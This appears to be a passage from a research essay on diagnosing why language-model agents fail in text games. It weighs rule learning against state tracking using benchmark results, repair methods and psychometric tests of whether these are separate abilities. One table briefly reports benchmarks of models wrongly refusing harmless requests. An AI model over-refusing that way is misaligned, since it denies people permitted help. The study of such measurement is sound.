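Measuring an interaction takes many runs. With 100 independent runs per condition and success rates near 50%, the standard error is about 5 points for each score, 7 for the difference between two scores, and 10 for the interaction. Starting all four copies from the same saved runs should reduce the error. It also shows which runs fail without a given sentence but succeed with it, although each starting point needs several attempts if the model chooses its words with some randomness.

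The design assumes that the agent reads and uses the extra sentence. If all four scores are equal, the agent may have lacked something else or ignored the help. In *OdysseyArena*, Llama 3.1 8B did little better on the lights puzzle with the rules than without them, which could have either explanation.

It also assumes that each sentence reveals nothing about the other factor, which is hard to arrange. "You can hold only one object at a time" gives the agent a reason to check its hand, and "You are holding a knife" suggests that the knife matters. The experimenter could weaken these hints by listing the rule among several others and describing the whole room. A fifth copy could get a true but useless sentence, such as "The fridge is white." If that helped too, any new text might be enough to stop the agent from copying its last command.

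Finally, the experimenter must supply only information that the agent already had evidence for. Telling an agent where an unseen key is will probably help it, but not by correcting an inductive or grounded failure.

### Adding information to TALES prompts

None of the following experiments meets all four conditions, but some come close to meeting two or three. Cui and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on the ten TextWorld cooking games. They added kinds of information that other projects had included in their prompts.

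| Extra information in the prompt | Score (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18 |
| Command templates | 32 |
| Command templates and environment rules (two prompts) | 28 and 28 |
| List of valid actions at every step | 39 |

The templates show the form of each command, and one of the rules is that the player can cook only in the kitchen. The prompts that included such rules scored slightly lower than the one with templates alone, so the rules showed no sign of helping further. With only ten games, a gap of four points could easily be chance.

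The model could have read the templates by typing "help", which the standard prompt recommends when an agent is stuck. Part of the gain from 18% to about 30% may therefore come from supplying information the model never retrieved. Not retrieving it is closer to a failure of strategy than of induction.

Giving the agent a list of valid actions helps it most but is least useful for diagnosis, because the list reveals both rules and state. For the agent with the knife, the list might include "put knife on counter" and "go to fridge" but not "take apple". The first command shows that the agent is holding the knife. Since the apple is in front of the agent, the absence of "take apple" suggests that the agent can't take anything while its hand is full. The list also gives the exact wording that the parser accepts. An agent that only chooses from the list can avoid the failed command without understanding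 any of this.

Even with the list, the model missed 61% of the available points. The list doesn't indicate which valid actions are useful, so poor strategy probably accounts for much of this loss. The strongest models get full scores on these games without help, so the experiment can't show what they lack on harder ones.

Cui and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, in which a model plays many games and adjusts its behavior to earn more reward. They compared a plain prompt with one that included the output of the "help" command and one that listed the valid actions, averaging the results over three training runs.

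| Framework | Effect of the help text | Effect of the list of valid actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TextWorld | Higher score | No comparable gain |
| TextWorldExpress | No change | Much higher score |
| ALFWorld | Higher score | Much higher score |
| ScienceWorld | Higher score | Lower score |

TextWorldExpress is a useful control. Its help text only repeats the goal, and adding it made no difference. This suggests that the gains elsewhere came from the information in the help text, not just from the additional text.

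The list of valid actions raised success rates by up to 60%, but it did not help in TextWorld or ScienceWorld. Cui and colleagues point out that some actions in these two frameworks make the task impossible to finish and can look harmless in a list. This can't be the whole explanation, because TextWorldExpress also has such actions and its scores rose sharply. In ScienceWorld, the list can also become so long that it fills the prompt with useless options. Training with the list took about 54 hours on average, compared with 22 without it.

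On TextWorld, the list gave the largest gain in the first experiment but no comparable gain after training. The same information can evidently help a model in one setup and not in another, so a single comparison is weak evidence about what the model lacks.

### Simon Says as a control

It makes sense to check that an agent can follow instructions before asking whether it lacks a rule or a fact about the state. The Simon Says games in TALES test this while requiring the agent to learn almost nothing. The basic version shows the agent which command to type at each turn, and the version with memory shows the whole list at the start. Each correct command earns a point, and any mistake restarts the game. The sequences have 10, 50 or 100 commands.

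In the two-by-two design, both games supply the rule, but the basic game also supplies everything the agent needs to know about the state, while the memory game makes the agent keep track of its place in the list. A model that does well on the basic game and badly on the memory game probably has trouble with tracking, since the rule is the same in both.

Across models, the average Simon Says score has a Pearson correlation of 0.79 with the overall TALES score. This correlation is slightly inflated because nine of the 122 games in the overall score are versions of Simon Says. If scores on those nine vary twice as much between models as the average score on the other 113, a correlation of 0.79 with the overall score corresponds to about 0.73 with the other games.

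A correlation of that size makes Simon Says a good screening test, but it doesn't show that poor instruction-following causes failures in the other games. Larger and newer models tend to be better at everything, which would produce a correlation anyway. The test is also of little use for the best models. Claude Fable 5 scored 100.0 on TextWorldExpress, so it must have played every Simon Says game perfectly, yet it scored only 22.8 on Jericho.

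### Showing the whole environment in GroundAct

GroundAct comes closest to supplying only the missing state. An agent normally has to explore to find objects and learn their properties. Wang and colleagues compared this with giving the agent the complete environment graph, a structured description of every room, object and agent. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in each condition.

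| Task type | Model | Normal view | Complete graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool use | Qwen2.5-72B | 56.4 | 84.0 |
| Implicit collaboration | Qwen2.5-72B | 65.4 | 42.5 |
| Implicit collaboration | DeepSeek-V3 | 63.0 | 54.0 |

In a tool-use task, the agent might be asked to clean a table, which requires finding and picking up a cleaning tool. In an implicit collaboration task, it might have to move a dining table that is too heavy for one agent, without being told to ask for help. The graph improved tool use and harmed implicit collaboration at every model size tested. Its effect was mixed on tasks that require comparing properties, such as moving the heaviest cup.

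Because the graph gives the agent the tools' locations, Wang and colleagues conclude that search is the bottleneck in tool use. If they are right, most of the gain doesn't reflect grounded failures as defined here, because an agent that hasn't yet found a sponge has no evidence about where it is. To measure grounded failures, an experimenter would have to supply only facts the agent had already observed. The graph may also reveal rules, since the simulator stores with each tool a list of the actions it makes possible.

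The fall in implicit collaboration is harder to fit into the design, because no diagnosis in the table of invented scores predicts that extra information will make an agent worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that the one fact that matters, the object's weight, is hard to find among the graph's many irrelevant properties. Alternatively, the graph may have added a lot of text but little new information, since a single model controls all the agents in these tasks and the paper describes it as having "full state visibility" even in the normal setup.

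A simple follow-up would supply only the table's weight and each agent's load limit. If that raised the score while the full graph lowered it, the problem would be in how the agent reads a long description. Until someone runs this test, the lower score with the graph is not evidence that the agents already knew the relevant part of the state.

### When a repair works

Researchers often build a method to fix one kind of failure and treat its success as evidence that agents were failing in that way. This evidence is weaker if the method also fixes other kinds of failure.

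Suppose a prompt that asks the agent to describe its situation fixes 80% of the failures caused by a lost state and 40% of those caused by an unlearned rule. If the two causes were equally likely beforehand, then by Bayes' rule a success makes a lost state only twice as likely as an unlearned rule. If the prompt fixed just 5% of the unlearned-rule failures, a lost state would be 16 times as likely. Papers usually report how often a repair works overall, which doesn't show how often it works for each cause.

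A repair can also fix something more basic than its target. Wang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B on 1,942 successful runs by a larger one, and its score on tool use rose from 1.8% to 45.0%. Its score on direct commands, such as putting a named cup on a named table, also rose, from 0.6% to 76.3%. A model that can't carry out direct commands will fail at tool use whatever it knows about tools, so the gain in tool use doesn't show that the model hadn't known how to choose them. Its score on implicit collaboration rose only from 1.5% to 5.5%.

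### Reflecting on state and goal

ReflAct, the prompt by Kim and colleagues, asks an agent to reflect on its state in relation to its goal. It looks like a repair for grounded failures. They compared it with ReAct, a standard method in which the agent writes a thought about what to do next before each action. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model and prompt | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Jericho |
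| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, ReAct | 85.1 | 55.9 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o, ReflAct | 93.3 | 57.8 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ReAct | 29.1 | 27.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ReflAct | 60.5 | 33.2 | 10.0 |

Llama's gain on ALFWorld is very large. The Jericho results are less certain because that test had only 20 games, and GPT-4o improved by completing three more of them.

When Kim and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to state only its current state or only its goal, it did worse than with ReAct. The benefit of ReflAct came from relating the two. If the agents had failed only because they lost track of the state, stating it should have been enough, so this result suggests that ReflAct improves strategy as well as grounding. In one Jericho game, the agent needed something to help it breathe while swimming. The ReAct agent found a shovel and kept digging with it. The ReflAct agent noted that it still had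 no breathing tool, found a snorkel and went to the ocean. The ReAct agent knew it was holding a shovel, so its mistake was to lose track of the goal.

ReflAct can also help with rules, as when an agent worked out where it had to stand to cool its lettuce. Kim and colleagues report that ReflAct reduced the share of actions that produced errors such as "Nothing happens", but this doesn't show which kind of failure became rarer.

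Kim and colleagues also tested replacing the agent's own thoughts with state descriptions from a separate trained model. Performance fell, which they attribute to incorrect guidance. A failed repair is therefore also weak evidence, because the agent may have needed the state but received a wrong or unhelpful description of it.

### Gathering and repeating the relevant facts

Jiang and colleagues examined 30 failed GPT-5-mini runs from each of two benchmarks to see whether the agent had lacked the information it needed or had overlooked it. They then designed ACCORD based on what they found.

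| Benchmark | Incomplete | Overlooked | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | 8 | 20 | 2 |
| AppWorld (everyday apps such as email and shopping) | 11 | 10 | 9 |

The program that produced the ALFWorld counts has no category for an unlearned rule, so the counts may overstate how dominant grounded failures are. The overlooked group includes agents that never picked up an object they had seen, but also agents that never cleaned, heated or cooled it as required, or never put enough of the required objects in the right place. An agent that had not learned how to use a microwave could easily be counted in this group.

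In AppWorld, where a language model assigned the labels, "incomplete" includes assuming the wrong name for a piece of data, such as "card_id" when the app requires "payment_card_id". The name is part of how the interface works, so an agent that gets it wrong is missing a rule rather than a fact about the current state.

In AppWorld, ACCORD uses a second agent to check each action that would change something. This agent looks for evidence in the history, makes its own read-only queries, and blocks the action if it finds a conflict. In ALFWorld, the second agent only reports the state, including where the main agent is, what it is holding, and which containers it has not visited. The main agent then chooses its action again.

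On ALFWorld, ACCORD raised GPT-5-mini's score from 77 to 85 of 109 tasks. Two sizes of Qwen3.5 also solved eight more tasks each. A second chance to choose an action is unlikely to explain the gain, because Self-Refine, which had GPT-5-mini revise each action without new facts from the environment, lowered its score to 68.

The size of the gain tests the diagnosis better than the mere presence of one. With ReAct, GPT-5-mini failed 32 tasks. If two thirds of those failures came from overlooked information, as in the sample, a good reminder should have been able to prevent about 21 of them. ACCORD led to only eight fewer failures, even though it also told the agent to explore first and listed unvisited containers, which should help with incomplete information too. Either the agent often ignored the report, or many of the "overlooked" failures had another cause.

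AppWorld shows how a sensible repair can fail even when the diagnosis is right. Jiang and colleagues tried each part of the prompt separately on the easier set of tasks:

| Version, with GPT-5-mini | Tasks completed (%) |
| --- | --- |
| ReAct | 63.7 |
| Told to explore first | 61.9 |
| Told to inspect content instead of guessing | 69.6 |
| Both instructions | 72.0 |
| Both instructions and the checking agent | 78.0 |

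Over a third of the sampled AppWorld failures involved missing information, yet telling the agent to explore first did not help on its own. Jiang and colleagues think that an early survey gathers facts before the agent knows which ones it will need, and that the useful ones are buried by the time it acts. Combining the two instructions scored 72.0, compared with 61.9 for exploring first alone, 69.6 for the other instruction alone, and 63.7 for neither. The combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate effects by 4.2 points, which is too small to tell from chance without repeated runs.

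### Keeping several hypotheses about the state

Ding and colleagues designed LAMB for cases in which the agent can't yet know the state. An agent looking for a laptop might have ruled out the dresser but still need to consider the bed, a drawer and a shelf. LAMB stores one shared record of the evidence and eight weighted hypotheses, all as lists of numbers instead of text. After each action, it compares how well each hypothesis i predicted the result:

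εᵢ = ℓᵢ − (1/K) Σⱼ ℓⱼ

Here ℓᵢ is the log-probability that hypothesis i assigned to the result, and K is the number of hypotheses. A positive ε means the hypothesis predicted better than average. LAMB uses ε to update the hypotheses and then recalculates their weights.

Ding and colleagues trained several versions on expert demonstrations and tested each on 200 ALFWorld tasks with a limit of 50 steps.

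| Version | Tasks completed (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Full system | 95.5 |
| Without the shared record | 93.5 |
| Without the separate hypotheses | 90.5 |
| Without any of this memory when choosing actions | 82.0 |
| With a memory of the same length but no such structure | 51.5 |

The hypotheses account for only five points. An agent with no memory beyond its last action still completes 82% of the tasks, because it also reads the latest observation and a list of available actions. Since the demonstrations can teach the rules during training, the increase from 82.0% to 95.5% roughly measures the effect of supplying the state to an agent that already has the rules. Most of the failures that remain after such training seem to come from missing memory. But the memory could include rules that the agent picked up during the run, so the increase can't be attributed to state alone.

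Agents did much worse with the unstructured memory than with no memory, as they did with the complete graph in GroundAct's collaboration tasks. Information in a form an agent can't use well can make it perform worse than it would without that information.

LAMB also eliminated the failed retries that were common with PABU's text memory. TALES would count many such retries as Rule Learning failures, although Ding and colleagues built LAMB to track an uncertain state. The retries could have disappeared either because LAMB retained the information that an action had failed or because it learned from the demonstrations not to repeat actions, since experts presumably rarely repeat them.

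### Testing a repair on known faults

Researchers could test whether a repair fixes only one kind of fault by causing the faults themselves. In one group of runs, they could insert a false message that the agent has put down the knife. In another, they could secretly change a rule, such as making food cool only in the sink. They would then give both groups the same state reminder. If it rescued most agents in the first group and few in the second, its success on ordinary failures would be good evidence that those agents had lost track of the state.

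A repair could look more effective on artificial faults than on the natural ones it is meant to diagnose. An agent misled by a false message has no competing habit to overcome, but an agent that ignored a true message may also ignore the reminder.

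## Whether the two are separate abilities

If a repair worked for agents with one kind of fault but not the other, that would show that the faults differ, but not that a language model has separate abilities for learning rules and keeping track of its situation. Cui and colleagues call Rule Learning, Situated Awareness and Strategic Action "atomic" competencies, which suggests that none of them reduces to the others. Their argument is about what acting in an environment requires, so it supports weaker conclusions about the model than "atomic" implies.

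### The argument from problem spaces

The argument draws on Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, who described problem solving as a search through a "problem space". Such a space consists of a set of states and a set of operators, which are actions that turn one state into another. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Playing a text game is a search through a problem space.
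2. To search well, an agent has to know what the operators do, know which state it is in, and choose well among the operators.
3. An unfamiliar environment gives the agent none of this in advance, so it needs a competency for each: Rule Learning for the operators, Situated Awareness for the state, and Strategic Action for the choice.
4. No competency can do another's work. Knowing the one-object rule, for example, doesn't tell an agent whether its hand is full.
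5. The three competencies are therefore atomic.

The first two steps seem right for text games. The second is close to a definition, since working out T(s, a) requires both T and s. The third is mostly right, although a model starts with a lot of information about kitchens and doors. The fourth is true of the information an agent needs, but the modeller partly chooses where to divide that information. For example, the Bayes-adaptive POMDP describes the same games but counts the unknown rules as part of the hidden state.

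Even if inductive and grounded reasoning can't replace each other, it doesn't follow that they are separate abilities. A language model might have a single ability to find the relevant earlier messages and use them when it chooses an action. That ability could supply both the fact "my hand is full" and the rule "a full hand can't take anything", and a weakness in it would produce both kinds of failure.

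Cui and colleagues describe the competencies as properties of the loop between agent and environment. Read this way, "atomic" refers to the demands of the task, and the argument largely succeeds. But a high count of Rule Learning failures would then show only that a model often failed to meet one of those demands, which could happen for many reasons.

### From four skills to three

The boundaries between the four skills in the 2025 version of TALES were already uncertain. Cui and colleagues noted then that an agent's failure to walk between two rooms could be a spatial failure, if it had planned a wrong route, or a grounded one, if it had tried to go directly between rooms that don't connect. They also wrote that agents typically use grounded reasoning together with another skill. This makes it hard to show that grounded reasoning is a separate ability.

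The shorter list has the advantage of being based on a principle. Under Newell's scheme, spatial reasoning could be dropped as a category because its parts fit elsewhere: the map belongs to the rules, the player's position to the state, and the choice of route to strategy. But the same kind of reasoning could change the list again. One could merge rules and state, as the Bayes-adaptive model does, or split Rule Learning into collecting evidence and drawing conclusions from it, since the bandit agents were much better at the second than the first. The number of categories depends on the starting theory, so only measurement can show whether any list matches the abilities of actual models.

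### Measures that should disagree

Psychologists typically judge whether two abilities are separate by comparing how tests rank people. Tests of the same ability should rank people similarly (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should rank them less similarly (discriminant validity). In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring each ability by several methods, because two scores can agree simply because the tests use the same method.

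For language-model agents, the two abilities would be learning rules and tracking the state, and the two methods could be running the replay detectors and asking the agent questions during play. The table shows invented correlations across models under three hypotheses.

| Measures compared | Two abilities | One ability | Method matters most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same ability, different methods | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
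| Different abilities, same method | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Different abilities, different methods | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Even if there are two abilities, they should be correlated, because an agent that loses track of the state will also learn rules badly. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends checking whether scores are related in the ways a theory predicts. The argument from problem spaces doesn't imply how strong the correlation between the two abilities should be.

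Nobody seems to have filled in this table for rules and state, but Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran a similar test on 53 models and 56 benchmarks of other abilities. For a pair of benchmarks, they fitted a standard model of test answers:

P(model m answers item i correctly) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θₘ − bᵢ)))

Here θₘ is the ability of model m, and bᵢ is the difficulty of item i. One version gave each model a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate ability for each. The two versions were then compared on how well they predicted held-out answers, measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one.

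| Benchmarks compared | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning with reasoning | 0.016 |
| Knowledge with knowledge | 0.002 |
| Reasoning with knowledge | 0.011 |
| Refusal with refusal | 0.021 |
| Over-refusal with over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Refusal with over-refusal | 0.062 |

Assuming separate abilities helped less when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other tested knowledge than when both tested reasoning, even though reasoning and knowledge sound at least as different as learning rules and tracking a state. The results did separate refusing harmful requests from wrongly refusing harmless ones. But this separation may still reflect a single trait, because a cautious model does well on the first and badly on the second, and the version with one shared ability can't represent an inverse relationship.

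Desai and colleagues also found that a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). The same problem could affect TALES, because both of its detectors run on the same trajectories, and a model that takes more steps gives both more chances to flag a failure.

### Double dissociation

A double dissociation would be stronger evidence that the two abilities are separate. Suppose a model scores 80 on a rule test and 80 on a state test. One intervention lowers the rule score to 40 and leaves the state score alone, and another does the reverse. The first result by itself could mean that the rule test is harder and that any damage to the model lowers the rule score first, but that wouldn't explain why the second intervention lowered only the state score.

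With thinking turned on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hand-labelled inductive failures fell, but its grounded failures did not. This looks like half of a double dissociation. Even if larger counts confirmed it, the other half would require a change that reduced only grounded failures.

Researchers who study language disorders have tested for dissociations by damaging neural networks. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) disabled one unit at a time in a network that repeats words. The result was only a single dissociation, because all the damaged networks made more errors on invented words than on real ones.

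A double dissociation isn't conclusive evidence of separate abilities either. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) cites 1993 work by Plaut and Shallice in which graded damage to a small network with no separate modules produced crossed deficits. Whether two abilities are separate may also depend on the model's design. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) reports that the functions behind two language disorders overlapped in an ordinary model but were more localized in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks.

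### Two correlations from seven models

The closest evidence from text games comes from Cui and colleagues, who compared seven models' gains on Jericho after step 100 with the models' behavior before that step. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano.

| Behavior in the first 100 steps | Rank correlation with the later gain |
| --- | --- |
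| Observations stay varied late in the run | 0.929 |
| Score recovers after a stall | 0.919 |
| Rule Learning failures outside Jericho | −0.821 |
| Best score comes late | 0.786 |
| Score gained in steps 76–100 | 0.750 |
| Situated Awareness failures outside Jericho | −0.393 |

If the two failure rates measured the same thing equally well, they should predict the gain about equally well. The gap between their correlations with the gain, −0.821 and −0.393, is therefore a hint of discriminant validity, but seven models are too few to establish much. Swapping two adjacent models in one ranking could change a correlation by as much as 0.21. By chance alone, a correlation at least as strong as −0.821 in either direction would occur about 3% of the time, and one at least as strong as −0.393 about 40% of the time. The 3% is weaker evidence than it would be for a single predictor, because the table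 has six and each could produce a strong correlation by chance.

Cui and colleagues don't report a test of the difference between the two correlations. A rough one transforms each correlation ρ as follows:

z = ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)), with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

For seven models, the standard error is 0.5. The approximate 95% intervals run from −0.97 to −0.18 for Rule Learning and from −0.88 to 0.51 for Situated Awareness, and overlap a great deal. If the correlations came from different sets of models, a gap this large would arise by chance about 29% of the time. Both correlations come from the same models, so a proper test also needs the correlation between the two failure rates. If that correlation were 0.5, a gap this large would arise by chance about 21% of the time.

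A real difference could also have more mundane explanations, such as one measure being noisier than the other. Noise in a measure weakens its correlation with the gain. If the gain itself contains no noise, the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the measure's reliability. If both failure rates truly correlated with the gain at −0.8, but one had a reliability of 0.9 and the other 0.4, the observed correlations would be −0.76 and −0.51.

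The Rule Learning detector also flags loops, and an agent in a loop sees few new observations. The best predictor in the table measures how many new observations an agent still sees, so the detector and the predictor may both reflect whether a model gets stuck, whatever the cause. The seven models also differ widely in general ability. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 score above 61 on TALES, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano score below 25. Strong models may simply make fewer mistakes and also gain more from extra steps.

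### The common factor in model scores

Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis measures this by looking for a single score per model that accounts for as much of the variation across tests as possible. In a related method, principal component analysis, if all K tests correlate with each other at r, the share that the first component explains is:

share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

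Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one factor explained 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. Five unrelated tests would give 20%, and five perfectly correlated ones 100%. Newer models are better at everything, which inflates the figure, but it was still 77% after he removed the trend over time. He gives 40–60% as typical of human test batteries. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that one factor explained 75% of the variance for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

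Some tests are related in ways the common factor doesn't explain. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also supports a single general factor but finds leftover correlations between tests with similar content. When Krakauer looked only at the four models from the period when reasoning models arrived, the first component's share of the variance fell to 64%, though four models is a very small sample. After he removed the common factor from the scores of all 19 models, the two hardest tests, in mathematics and science, still correlated at 0.59. Most of the other leftover correlations were negative, and the average over all pairs was −0.24. Removing a factor on which five tests load almost equally forces that average to be near −0.25, so it isn't evidence of opposing abilities.

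None of these analyses included separate measures of rule learning and state tracking. They do suggest that the two failure rates will correlate across models whether or not the abilities are distinct. One response is to remove general ability G from the correlation between the rule measure R and the state measure S:

r(R, S without G) = (r_RS − r_RG × r_SG) / √((1 − r_RG²)(1 − r_SG²))

If scores for inductive and grounded reasoning each correlate with general ability at 0.8 and with each other at 0.7, their correlation falls to 0.17 after controlling for general ability. This could mean that the abilities are separate, or that both tests measure general ability plus noise. Showing that they are separate would require a second measure of rule learning that still correlates with the first after the same adjustment. Cui and colleagues have released enough trajectories to begin testing this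 with dozens of models.

A shared factor doesn't prove a shared mechanism either. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes the analogy between model scores and human abilities as mathematical, not cognitive. Rule learning and state tracking might improve together because developers use similar data and more computing power, even if the two abilities rely on different parts of the network. People's scores also share a common factor, yet brain damage can impair one ability and spare another.

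### Tests of updating and of switching rules

Two of the tests by Haznitrama and colleagues come close to measuring the two abilities. In one, the model opens boxes to look for hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes it has already found empty. In the other, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, it matches cards by color, shape or number without being told which one to use, and the rule changes after five correct matches in a row. In both tests, the model can read the full history of its moves.

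Adding automatic notes that restated the situation and past actions at every turn had no significant effect on the box task (p = 0.16 and 0.84 in two settings). On the harder card task with images, the benefit fell just short of significance (p = 0.052). This is at most a hint of one half of a dissociation, since p-values of 0.052 and 0.16 don't show that two effects differ.

The convergent evidence is also weak. Across ten models, the box task correlated at 0.43 with a long-text test chosen because it should need the same ability, and the card task correlated at 0.24 with a test of task switching. Neither correlation was significant. The average of all the study's tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks, but averages tend to correlate more strongly than single tests because they are less noisy.

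The box task also shows that how an error is classified depends on the definitions used. Haznitrama and colleagues count reopening an empty box as a state-tracking error, but repeating a failed action when the state has not changed is an inductive failure under the criteria for hand-labelling TALES transcripts.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also check whether a model represents rules and states separately. They usually do this by probing, which means training a simple classifier to read a particular fact from the network's internal activity. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. In 2023, researchers found that the model's activity encoded the current board position, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts.

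*Beyond World Models* (2025) defines a world model as tracking both states and the rules that change them, but the Othello result it describes is a readout of the board, which is evidence about state. The model's legal moves suggest that it also uses the rules, but a probe could not learn to detect that a rule holds, because probes learn by comparing cases and Othello's rules are the same in every game.

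No published study seems to have probed a text-game agent for both abilities. One could build household games in which half the kitchens let the player carry only one object at a time and half have no such limit, and the agent has to find out which kind it is in. One probe would look for a signal in the model that its hand is full, and another for a signal that the limit applies. The experimenter would then alter each signal, because a probe can find information that the model never uses. If altering the first changed only what the agent said about its hand, and altering the second changed only what it said about the limit, that would be a double dissociation within a single model.

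*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) separates the two abilities by task instead. In it, a language model turned a game's written rules into a working simulator, and the paper identifies such models' weakness as keeping a state up to date over a long interaction. But reading rules from a text is much easier than inferring them from failed commands, so the simulator result doesn't show that models are better at rule learning in the TALES sense. The paper also says it does not prove an inherent limitation.

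### Whether the distinction needs separate abilities

A developer may not care how a model is organized inside. The distinction could still be useful if it helps to choose a repair, such as a store of learned rules or a tracker of the current state. *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) presents an agent that keeps the two apart. A language model predicts the next state and reward from the current state sₜ, a possible action aₜ and its present understanding of the rules, Gₖ:

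(ŝₜ₊₁, r̂ₜ₊₁) ~ p(· | sₜ, aₜ, Gₖ)

One model makes the whole prediction, so the design doesn't depend on whether the two are separate abilities. It separates rules from state because an agent should keep a rule for the whole game but update its record of the state as the game changes. An agent that mixes the two might record "the apple can't be taken" as a rule, when this was true only while its hand was full.

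This seems a good reason to keep both categories, but their value then depends on whether the repairs work on different failures. If a rule store and a state tracker fixed the same runs, the label would not help a developer choose between them. A developer who can easily add both also has less need for a diagnosis, unless the extra text does harm, as the complete description of the environment did on some of GroundAct's tasks.
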